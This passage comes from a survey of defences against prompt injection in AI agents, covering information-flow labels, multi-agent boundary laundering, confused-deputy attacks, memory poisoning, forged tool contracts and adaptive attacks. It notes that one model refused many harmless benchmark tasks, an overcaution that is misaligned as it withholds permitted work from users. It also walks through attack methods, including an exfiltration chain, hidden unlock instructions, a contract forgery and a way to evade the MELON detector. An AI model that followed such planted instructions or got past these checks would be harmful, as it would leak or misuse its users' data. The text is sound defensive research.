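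The path may now fill the field for a file path, but the agent cannot use it to choose the operation. The word "approved" in the log cannot fill the field that records whether someone has approved the change, because that field requires a reference to a real approval in a trusted system. The policy defines in advance which releases are possible, so the log's author cannot create a new kind.

Santos-Grueiro compared this with checking only that each call had the correct format. In all 192 test cases, format checking let an unauthorised action run. The full system blocked every unauthorised action and still let every legitimate one run. The cases were purpose-built, so they show that a correctly formatted value can still be unauthorised, but not how often this happens in practice.

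The guarantee also depends on the checks, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim they are complete. A check that accepts any registered supplier would let an email redirect Acme's payment to another supplier on the list. The check has to require an account registered to the supplier the user named.

Writing such checks takes considerable work. The policies for 24 tools and other endpoints covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and the checking code needed 141 tests. An audit initially found 18 problems, including releases with no specified destination and approvals written in ordinary language. A company connecting an agent to its own systems would probably make similar mistakes.

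### Approving data once or approving every call

When no rule can settle whether to trust something, the system can ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) presents Prudentia, a Microsoft system built on FIDES and designed to ask less often. Prudentia gives the planner the label of its context and the policy for each tool, so it can avoid calls that would need approval. Before the planner opens a hidden variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

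The planner can then ask the user to endorse the variable. If the user agrees, the contents become T and the context stays at T. The planner can also open the variable without asking, but this lowers the context to U, so each later consequential call needs approval. Opening it without asking is better if no such calls will follow. But if an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

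Before it reads the text, the planner decides whether to request endorsement, so the text cannot influence the request. This meets the condition set by Myers and colleagues, at least until the user endorses something hostile.

Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent relies on people in two ways. Let vᵢ be the number of times a person has to step in during task i. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

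HITL load = Σ vᵢ, over completed tasks.

TCR@k, the task completion rate, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions (vᵢ ≤ k). TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human help.

Take an agent with four requests:

| Request | Completed | Interventions, approving each call | Interventions, with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rent to a saved account | Yes | 0 | 0 |
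| Pay Acme using its email | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Do the ten tasks in an email | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Rebook a trip | No | 3 | 3 |

Approving each call gives a load of 0 + 1 + 10 = 11, and endorsement reduces it to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The three interventions in the failed task do not count towards the load. TCR@0 is 1/4 either way, because only the rent payment needs no intervention. TCR@1 rises from 2/4 to 3/4 with endorsement.

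On AgentDojo, the best results came from two different models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia had a human-intervention load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. This is roughly one intervention for every four completed tasks, compared with one for every two under FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%). With o3-mini, the loads were much closer, at about 17 for Prudentia and 18.8 for FIDES.

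The nine-point gain in tasks completed without help must come from better planning, such as leaving variables closed when the task does not require opening them. Endorsement cannot explain it, because asking for endorsement counts as an intervention. Endorsement matters more for tasks where the agent must read untrusted data before choosing its next action. Prudentia reduced the load by up to 2.5 times on those tasks.

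These measures also change how earlier results should be interpreted. Kolluri and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that never has to ask permission. Many products ask the user before consequential actions, so an unprotected agent in one of them would interrupt its user more often than a protected one. This argument is fair for those products but does not apply to people who let their agents run without asking.

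HITL load probably understates the user's work. In most failed runs, the agent repeatedly attempted calls that broke the policy, and a real user would have had to handle at least some of those requests. The measure also counts reading and endorsing a long email as one intervention, the same as approving a payment.

Prudentia needed no human help on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, and no attack succeeded. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text, so there was nothing to endorse.

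### What the person approving can see

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop every consequential call caused by an attack. Their tests therefore measure how often the agent asks for help, but not whether people answer correctly.

Users may approve requests out of habit, as Willison expected in 2023. Kolluri and colleagues share this concern, but the studies they cite are from 2011 and 2016, before today's agents existed. Fewer requests should help, but HITL load alone doesn't show how much. Measuring the effect would require adding hostile requests to those that real users receive and counting how many of the hostile ones they approve.

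Even a careful user is a weak barrier against an attacker who can keep trying. If a user catches 95% of hostile requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

People may also lack the information they need. When an agent asks whether to pay an account, few users will know whether the number is Acme's. With no obvious reason to hesitate, they would approve a forged invoice. A request would be more useful if it showed that the number came from an email and differs from the one used last month. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing people where data came from and what its labels are, but they leave the screen design to future work. They also note that an attacker might manipulate the information on the screen. This could happen if the screen includes a summary by a model that has read the attacker's email.

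Endorsing a whole document creates a further problem. Suppose the email with ten tasks also contains an eleventh in invisible text, like the text that Greshake and colleagues hid on web pages. The user sees ten harmless tasks and endorses the email, but the planner also reads the hidden one. The context is still T, so the eleventh action runs without approval. Approving each call would have put the unexpected action on the screen, where the user could have noticed it, but Prudentia removes that step to save effort.

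Once the hostile text is in a trusted context, it could also lead the planner to open other messages from the attacker and ask the user to endorse them.

The system can reduce this risk by endorsing only what the user has seen. The quarantined model could extract the tasks as a plain list, which the system would show to the user and pass unchanged to the planner. An eleventh task could then reach the planner only if it also appeared on the user's screen. The user would still approve all ten tasks at once.

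Endorsements could also be limited to a purpose. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users give general approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Endorsement depends on the situation too, since a user might trust a colleague's email to list errands but not to change a password.

For payments, approving the exact call seems worth the extra interruption. In Louck's design, the user's authorisation works only once and covers a specific tool, value and amount. If the payee changes after the user approves, the authorisation no longer applies. This ensures that the agent makes the payment the user approved, but it doesn't confirm that the account belongs to Acme.

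Fewer approvals also give people fewer chances to catch the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading the request. Integrity rules do not prevent these mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. For large payments, a business could follow Clark and Wilson and have someone other than the requester give approval. The requester already expects a payment to Acme, so is likely to approve it.

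## Passing tasks and stored results between agents

Untrusted data can also become trusted without anyone deciding to endorse it. This happens when one agent copies the data into a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

### Each child treats its parent as its user

Many multi-agent systems use an arrangement called agent-as-tool, in which a parent agent calls a child agent like any other tool, by sending it a message and waiting for a result. The child treats the parent as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems in which these relationships form a tree. The person talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent.

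Suppose three agents handle the Acme invoice. An orchestrator plans the work, and a mail agent and a payments agent are its executors. Each of the three runs CaMeL with its own privileged model. The orchestrator's program might be:

```python
bill = mail_agent("Get the details of the Acme invoice")
payments_agent(f"Pay this bill: {bill}")
```

Neither the mail agent's planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads the invoice. But the last line inserts the invoice's text into the message for the payments agent. That agent's privileged model reads the message as its user's request and writes a program to carry it out. If the invoice contains an instruction to make a second payment, the program may include that payment.

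The invoice text is U inside the orchestrator and becomes T when it reaches the payments agent. Biba's invocation rule would forbid this.

### An attack through three protected agents

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. All three ran CaMeL without policies and used GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of all the job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The attack then went as follows:

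1. The database agent's program ran one query and returned the result, which its planner did not see.
2. The orchestrator's program had a quarantined model summarise the result, and the attacker's instruction survived the summary.
3. The program inserted the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent's privileged model read the message and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie on Slack and also emailed it to the attacker.

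The first two agents ran the same programs with or without the attack, so someone inspecting only their plans would have found nothing wrong.

Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. In the OMNI-Leak attack, text in public data causes a database agent to query a private database as well. The attack works only if it changes the plan of the agent that reads the text, which CaMeL prevents. It failed in all five of Peters-Gill and colleagues' trials.

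### Why control-flow integrity does not compose

A security property composes if a system has the property whenever all its parts do. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that control-flow integrity does not compose. Any tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data, even if every individual agent has it.

The proof relies on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

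- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call the tool and return its result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call the first tool and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. The two tools may be the same, and child agents count as tools.

Let A be the agent whose tool returns untrusted data. Since the tree contains more than one agent, A has a child or a parent.

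If A has a child, at least one request makes A call the untrusted tool and then send the child a message that depends on the result. The child plans from that message, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

**If A has a parent**, some message q makes A call the untrusted tool and return the result. Some request then makes the parent send q to A, followed by a second message that depends on A's answer. The plan A makes in response to the second message therefore depends on untrusted data that A itself returned.

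In both cases, untrusted data has shaped a plan, which system-wide control-flow integrity forbids. This can happen with only a mail agent and its parent. For example, a user might ask for a list of the week's emails and then for a reply to the most urgent one, and the parent might copy the urgent email into its second message to the mail agent.

The result means that at least one request exposes the system, but not necessarily every request. It would not apply to a system whose parent agents could send only fixed messages or the user's own words, because its assumption would then be false. Most general-purpose assistants do not restrict messages this way, since an orchestrator's main job is to pass one agent's findings to another.

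### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a child agent two arguments:

```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the bill in the variable 'bill'.",
    variables={"bill": bill},
)
```

The child's privileged model reads the message but not the contents of the variables. It writes a program that fetches those contents with a tool called `get_variable` and handles them as CaMeL handles any other tool result.

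The parent's model has instructions to put information from tools in `variables`, but it might not comply, so the interpreter enforces two rules. The message must not depend on any tool output, and values passed as variables keep their labels when they reach the child.

The rule about messages is enough to give the whole system control-flow integrity. Each child's plan depends on its message, which depends only on the parent's plan, and so on up to the user's request. Replacing each call to a child with that child's plan produces one large plan that untrusted data did not influence.

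The rule about labels lets policies work across agents. The payments agent can require a trusted recipient and refuse an account number that came from an email, even though a different agent read the email. Without the label, the payments agent would have no record of where the number came from.

The rule about messages is stricter than integrity requires, because it also excludes output from trusted tools. If a trusted supplier registry returned Acme's account number, the orchestrator would have to pass it as a variable, even though the payments agent's planner could safely read it. The design also requires every agent to take part, and an ordinary payments agent run by another company would probably put the variables straight into its model's context.

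### Security and utility on MultiAgentDojo

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four child agents under an orchestrator. In the banking suite, for example, separate agents handle transactions, files and account details. MultiAgentDojo keeps the original 97 tasks and 949 pairings of a task with an attack. Undefended models did about as well as on AgentDojo, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 5.2.

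Each cell below gives the result with no CaMeL, then with CaMeL on each agent separately, then with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
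| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 67.6% / 44.1% / 35.5% |

The 0.2% average for separate CaMeL agents comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs. All of them used boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator copied the websites' text into its messages to the Slack agent, which followed a planted instruction and sent a link to someone else.

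Boundary laundering may be rare here because AgentDojo's attacks aren't designed to cross between agents. A planted instruction succeeds only if a parent agent happens to copy it into a message and the receiving agent has the tool the instruction requires. An attacker who knew how the system divided its tools could target an agent with the required tool, so 0.2% probably understates the risk.

Most of the lost utility comes from CaMeL itself. Multi-CaMeL lowers utility by a further 8.7 points on average on this benchmark and by 3.2 points on the industrial tasks in AssetOpsBench. The further loss on AssetOpsBench was 16 points for GPT-4.1 but averaged less than one point for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

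Claude Fable 5's scores in the table are low because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised a test of prompt injection. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on this benchmark without any defence, so multi-CaMeL lowered its utility by 20.6 points with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

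A system can also complete a task without producing a useful result. Peters-Gill and colleagues publish a run of the website task in which multi-CaMeL blocks the attack and, by their account, completes the task. The feedback praised one site's clean design and the other's engaging posts, but the orchestrator's planner had written it into its program before any agent opened either website. The planner could have had a quarantined model write real feedback and passed it on as a variable, but the benchmark did not require this.

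### What multi-CaMeL leaves open

Branch steering still works across agents, because untrusted data can determine which of two fixed messages an orchestrator sends.

Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter's tracking of implicit flows, so a message could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. But it avoids the leak through repeated attempts because it does not retry failed programs.

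The guarantee covers only trees in which each call starts a fresh child. A child that remembered earlier calls might have untrusted results from one task in its context when it planned the next. If agents write to a shared queue or talk to one another as equals, there may be no single top-level request from which to derive a trusted plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose that information in these systems, too, should never become more trusted by passing between agents, but they have not yet shown how to enforce this.

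### Privileged agents as confused deputies

In the attack on the applicants' data, the database agent could not send email, but text it read caused the notification agent to send one. This makes the notification agent a confused deputy, a privileged party that acts for a less privileged one. An agent hostile from the start can also exploit a deputy.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated an attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web browser add-on that includes a search agent. The search agent cannot unlock the front door itself, but a hidden instruction from its developer makes it ask for the door to be unlocked before each search. The smart lock agent then unlocks the door. A search agent without this instruction could make the same request after reading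 a malicious web page. Ji and colleagues reproduced the attack on two other multi-agent systems.

A similar problem affected ServiceNow's Now Assist in 2025. This commercial product lets AI agents discover one another and work together. The security company AppOmni reported that attackers could abuse agent discovery to carry out unauthorised actions, even with the product's protection features on. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, a low-privileged agent could recruit a more privileged one to steal data. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) adds that attackers could also change records and raise their own privileges.

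AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", not a bug. One such default grouped agents into teams. AppOmni recommended supervising agents' actions, turning off settings that let them act autonomously and keeping their duties separate. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the warning, because it announced a monitoring product for Now Assist that November (AppOmni, 2025). But Ji and colleagues independently demonstrated the same weakness, and separating agents' duties is sound advice with or without the product.

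### SEAgent's rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what each program may do and the programs cannot change it. For each user request, it builds a graph of the agents, tools and databases involved, adding an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether any path in the graph matches a forbidden pattern.

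The rule against confused deputies is, in simplified form:

```
deny   agent A -> ... -> tool B
when   A is unverified and B is more than low-sensitivity
```

In the door attack, the path runs from the search agent to the smart lock agent to the unlocking tool. The search agent is unverified and the tool is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call however the request is worded. Another rule covers benign agents that read hostile text by blocking any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to one that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

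These rules work much like Biba's low-water mark, applied along a chain of agents. They would also block payment of the genuine Acme bill if SEAgent labelled the mail tool as external and unfiltered.

There is little evidence that SEAgent works across agents. Ji and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in the InjecAgent or AgentDojo tests, but those tests use a single agent. For confused deputies, they offer only the door example. They also ran two sets of multi-agent tasks, but without labels or policies, so the results measure speed and the effect of SEAgent's memory system, not how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation.

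In single-agent tests on a different benchmark, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then use it to reach those tools.

SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a harmful call gets through if no one wrote a rule for it. Its labels are also fixed in advance. If a developer marks a malicious agent as verified, the rule for unverified agents does not apply to it. When a rule requires the user's decision, the user can choose to allow the same path permanently. This exception overrides the rule, so a single careless approval could allow every later use of that path.

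### Stored summaries that lose their labels

Memory creates another boundary, between an agent that stores something and a planner that reads it later. Hu and colleagues give the example of a forged invoice with instructions to send all future payments to a new account. An agent saves a summary of the invoice. Weeks later, a planner takes the summary for one of the agent's own notes and pays the thief. SPA avoids this by hiding stored values from later planners, but many agents keep memories so that their planners can read them.

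*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a digital signature to every memory entry. The signature shows who wrote an entry but not what the writer read beforehand, so an agent's summary of a hostile document still carries a genuine signature. In the paper's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped an attacker from inserting entries under an unregistered name, but did not stop two other attacks in which the agent itself stored the hostile content.

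MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. Every link from a parent entry p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates the influence. Each entry has a risk level r from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry gets the highest risk among its strongly linked parents:

r(c) = max { r(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

where τ is a threshold that the deployment chooses. A gate then refuses a sensitive action if untrusted memory justifies one of its important arguments. It can also replace the argument with a value from a trusted source, if there is one.

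The guarantee holds only while every link in the chain stays above the threshold. Suppose an agent rewrites a hostile document five times and each new version keeps a weaker link to the one before, with weights of

0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216.

With τ = 0.3, the last link is too weak to count. The final version then has no strong parent, and MemLineage labels it trusted by default. An attacker might cause this by manipulating the language model that estimates the weights. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and note that a deployment can make the default untrusted, but this would block legitimate actions more often.

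MemLineage's main tests avoid the problem by giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1. It stopped all three scripted attacks under this setting, but its rule then becomes ordinary conservative tainting. In a further test on six pairs of AgentDojo banking tasks and attacks, no attack succeeded, and replacing bad arguments raised completed tasks from two without a defence to five. This result is optimistic because the replacement values came from the benchmark's own record of the correct bill. A real system would have to get them from a source such as a supplier registry.

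### Binding authority to origin

Louck argues that a memory's authority should depend on where it came from and never on an estimate of influence. The system records the origin when it stores an entry, based on the channel the entry arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted. Louck describes three ways to launder a memory:

- **Summarising.** The agent rewrites hostile text as its own note.
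- **Echoing through a trusted tool.** A trusted tool receives hostile content and returns it, so the content appears to come from the tool. Louck's design labels a tool's output as untrusted if any of its inputs were.
- **Faking agreement.** An attacker plants the same false value in several places. Louck's design counts only independent trusted sources as confirmation.

Across the eight models Louck tested, these three methods succeeded 47% of the time against a gate modelled on MemLineage and never against the origin-based design. The attacker can break that gate's links, so the 47% does not show that MemLineage would fail as often with every weight set to 1. Changing the gate's default to untrusted stopped laundering by summary in a smaller test, but echoes through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time.

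A model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach, found no violation of Louck's rule in 3,270 states of a system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument done partly by hand. Both results assume that the origin labels are correct. Louck also excludes memory shared between agents, so the guarantee does not cover a payments agent that reads what a mail agent stored.

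Hu and colleagues' ClawMMU follows Biba's low-water mark in its inheritance rule and also lets the owner revoke a source. Each stored page has a counter that increases when the owner revokes the page, and each summary records the counters of all its sources. If the user reports the Acme invoice as forged, its counter goes from 0 to 1. The next time an agent retrieves the summary, the system finds that the summary recorded a 0 and no longer accepts the summary's label. ClawMMU keeps the counters outside backups, so restoring an old backup does not make the summary valid again. Revocation cannot recover a payment the agent has already made.

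| | MemLineage | Louck's design | ClawMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets a summary's label | Parents with strong estimated influence | The origin of everything it came from | Its least trusted input, counting the model as untrusted |
| How an untrusted value can lead to an action | A trusted value replaces it, or the user may approve | Two independent trusted sources or the user confirm it | The owner approves |
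| Revoking what came from a bad source | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Missed influence can make a summary trusted | Wrong origin labels | No implementation or measurements yet |

### Memory that informs answers

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, compared MemLineage and Louck's design with their own system on MPBench, a benchmark of memory poisoning. Recall is the share of things the user explicitly asked the agent to remember that it could later report. The ranges cover four models:

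| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| MemLineage | 8.3–45.4% | 67.9–81.1% |
| Louck's design | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

The comparison puts both rival designs at a disadvantage because MPBench scores an agent's answers, while MemLineage and Louck's design mainly protect actions. Li and colleagues also applied Louck's rule by withholding every memory derived from outside content, although Louck lets an agent use such memories in answers if the agent shows their source. When they restricted only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's intention, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. The low recall therefore results from using the rule to protect answers, and does not show how much the rule would hinder an agent that only needs to protect payments.

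Protecting answers matters more when agents work together, because one agent's answer may become part of another's instructions. A mail agent that tells its orchestrator "the user has approved Acme's new account" has only answered a question, but the answer could lead to a payment.

SAFE-Mem tries to keep untrusted memories available while limiting what they can do. It divides each document into separate claims and ranks them by how strongly they could direct the agent:

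description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

A claim from a web page or email can serve only as a description, whatever its wording. The agent may report that an email announced a new account for Acme, but it may not treat this as a rule for future payments. The user can raise a claim's integrity level by explicitly asking the agent to remember it.

Each claim also has a scope, which limits whom it can apply to. Li and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about patient records using a memory shared by several users. One user planted entries that made the agent retrieve the wrong patient's records for another user. The attack succeeded 69.0% of the time with no defence, 44.4% of the time with SAFE-Mem running without its scope check, and never with the check in place. Louck's design also stopped every attack, but it removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless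 questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

A careless user can still defeat these labels. If an assistant offers to remember a recommendation from a hostile page and the user agrees, the system treats the recommendation as if it came from the user.

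## Labels, policies and adaptive attacks in deployed systems

In most tests so far, researchers set the labels themselves, often knowing which attacks to expect. Developers of real agents have to label their own data and write their own policies, and attackers can then study the result. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft gave developers a way to try this by releasing FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

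### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes four parts:

- Each piece of content has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is public, private or, for the most sensitive data, user identity.
- Tracking code runs around every tool call and works out the labels of the results.
- Enforcement code checks those labels before each tool runs.
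- A variable store holds untrusted results, which a quarantined model can process.

The framework works out how labels spread, but developers have to set them where data enters. They can label each item separately or all the output at once in the code of each tool that fetches data. They also have to configure tools that take consequential actions. Setting `accepts_untrusted=False` stops a tool from running once the model has read anything untrusted, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` limits how sensitive the context can be when the tool runs.

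Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker files a report that ends with an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. If the model follows the instruction, it can read the file, but the framework blocks the comment because the file's contents are private and the comment tool accepts only public context. The framework would also block an attempt to overwrite a file, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted context.

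Even this example seems to leave a gap, because the comment tool has a confidentiality limit but no integrity limit. If the agent had read nothing private, the report's author could apparently still dictate a public comment, such as a link to malware presented as a fix. Setting `accepts_untrusted=False` on the comment tool would prevent this, but the agent would then have to ask someone before replying to any report it had read.

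The current documentation from Microsoft gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement | On | If off, the framework tracks labels but blocks nothing |
| Response to a violation | Block | The developer can choose to ask the user instead |
| Hiding untrusted results | On | The main model receives a variable name |
| Integrity of unlabelled tool output | Untrusted | |
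| Confidentiality of unlabelled tool output | Public | |
| Model for quarantined queries | None | Queries return placeholder text until the developer supplies a model |

Microsoft's release post and documentation differ on how the framework treats unlabelled data. According to the release post, the output of an unlabelled tool is trusted. The documentation gives untrusted as the default, which is safer, but it also says that an individual content item without a label counts as trusted, and that a tool that declares no labels passes on the combined label of its inputs. Suppose a developer forgets to label a mail tool, and the agent calls it with a trusted search term from the user. The email it returns would be untrusted under the default but trusted under the rule about inputs. The documentation doesn't make clear which rule takes precedence, so developers would need to test this before relying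 on it.

The public default is also risky. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the framework treats salaries as public and lets the agent post them anywhere.

### Labels from other companies' tools

Agents increasingly use tools on other companies' servers, which they reach through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have built prototypes that send labels along with tool results. GitHub's MCP server can now label what it returns, and GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can enforce policies based on those labels if the user turns on an experimental setting.

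A server can also publish a policy for each of its tools. Microsoft's example policy for a chat tool lets the agent send a message if its context is trusted, or if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise the system asks the user. This is a form of robust declassification, because an attacker's text cannot by itself cause the agent to release private information.

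Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels for servers that send none. Someone must still describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that calculates its labels, and write or choose a policy. CaMeL requires much the same work.

### When the check receives wrong inputs

A policy engine can apply its rules correctly and still allow an attack if the labels it receives are wrong. GitHub's server labels content from public repositories untrusted and content from private ones trusted. If an employee copied a customer's bug report into a private repository, the customer's text would be labeled trusted. Microsoft's example policy blocks public posts only when the context is both untrusted and private, so it would not stop an instruction in that report from making the agent publish private code.

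Users can introduce the same error by pasting hostile text into a request, since all these systems treat the user's messages as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed did not adequately specify how to assign the first labels, and they expect deployments to fail at this step. A developer could provide a separate field for pasted text and label its contents U, but users would have to remember to use the field.

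Tool descriptions can be false too. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests inferring policies from the annotations that MCP servers attach to their tools. For example, a policy could always allow an agent to call a tool that its server marks as read-only and closed to the outside world. But a dishonest server could mark a dangerous tool that way.

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) studies this problem in a system that hides dangerous tools from the model. The system relies on a contract for each tool, which states what the tool needs before it can run (its preconditions, R), what it produces (its effects, E), its level of risk (ρ) and the authorisation it requires. A gate finds the lowest-weight sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the model only the next one. It shows a high-risk tool only if the tool also has the required authorisation.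 Even if the model follows every planted instruction, it cannot call a hidden tool, so an attacker has to make the gate wrongly show it.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of Acme's email. The payment tool does not help to produce a summary, so the gate hides it. Declaring the tool low-risk would not change this, because the gate considers risk only for tools that help reach the goal. But an attacker who controls the contract can declare that the tool runs from the starting state s₀ and produces the user's goal g:

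R ← s₀, E ← E ∪ g, ρ ← low.

The payment tool now appears to produce a summary in one step, so the gate shows it to the model. In a simulated registry of 100 tools, this attack exposed all eight dangerous tools that Iyer and Suresh Babu targeted. Raising the system's penalty for risky tools to 50 times its usual value did not help, because the forged contract declares the tool low-risk.

Their defence, ContractGuard, compares contracts with a trusted reference copy:

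1. It checks who signed each contract. If the signer is untrusted, it uses the reference copy, or removes the tool if there is none.
2. For contracts with a trusted signature, it compares the preconditions, effects, risk and authorisation with the reference and restores any that differ.
3. After a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract did not declare. This stops a tool from quietly recording that the user has approved a payment, for example.

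Iyer and Suresh Babu tested 256 combinations of changes against each of eight dangerous tools. With only the first two checks, seven of the tools were each vulnerable to at least one combination, and the task legitimately allowed the eighth. With all three checks, no combination worked. Six current models also called the exposed tools when ContractGuard was off and could not when it was on. The search had already revealed a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, which an attacker could defeat by keeping a trusted signature and deleting the authorisation requirement.

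These results depend on the reference copy. If an attacker changes it, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's values. If whoever approved the copy misunderstood what a tool does, ContractGuard will preserve the error. The third check also can't prevent a payment, because it runs after the money has been sent.

Finally, an action may bypass the check entirely. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server. If the agent can instead post a comment through a shell command or another company's server, those policies will not stop it. Microsoft recommends treating links to unapproved sites as public channels too, since an agent can leak data through a link's address.

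### Attacks designed for the defence

Even with correct labels and contracts, developers need to know whether a defence will withstand an attacker who studies it. Fixed benchmarks are poor evidence of this because their attacks predate the defence. A defence can score well by recognising the wording of those attacks, which a real attacker can change.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's own rules. In these attacks, an attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and modifies the best ones. They automated this process in several ways and also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

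Most of the defences had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Results for five of the defences against prompt injection were:

| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to mark which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
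| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2%. The attacker knew that MELON looks for tool calls that occur in both of its runs, and evaded it by writing instructions that took effect only in the first. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

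All twelve defences depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, FIDES or anything similar, so their results do not show that label checks would fail in the same way. To get past a label check, an attacker must do harm through actions the policy allows, or mislead a part of the system that relies on a model. But researchers had tested most of these label-based systems as they had tested the twelve defences, against attacks that did not adapt.

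Adaptive attacks can require few resources. The one Ma and colleagues used against CaMeL does not require the attacker to know which defence is running. It raised attack success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28.0%. Nasr and colleagues achieved a higher rate, 71%, probably in part because their search also used the detector's confidence scores.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work much better when the user lets the content the agent reads determine its action. "Pay £500 to this account" specifies the action and its details, while "pay the bill in this email" specifies only the action. "Do what this email asks" specifies neither, and requests like it were the most vulnerable. Plans written in advance also handle these requests worst.

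### Progent under an adaptive attack

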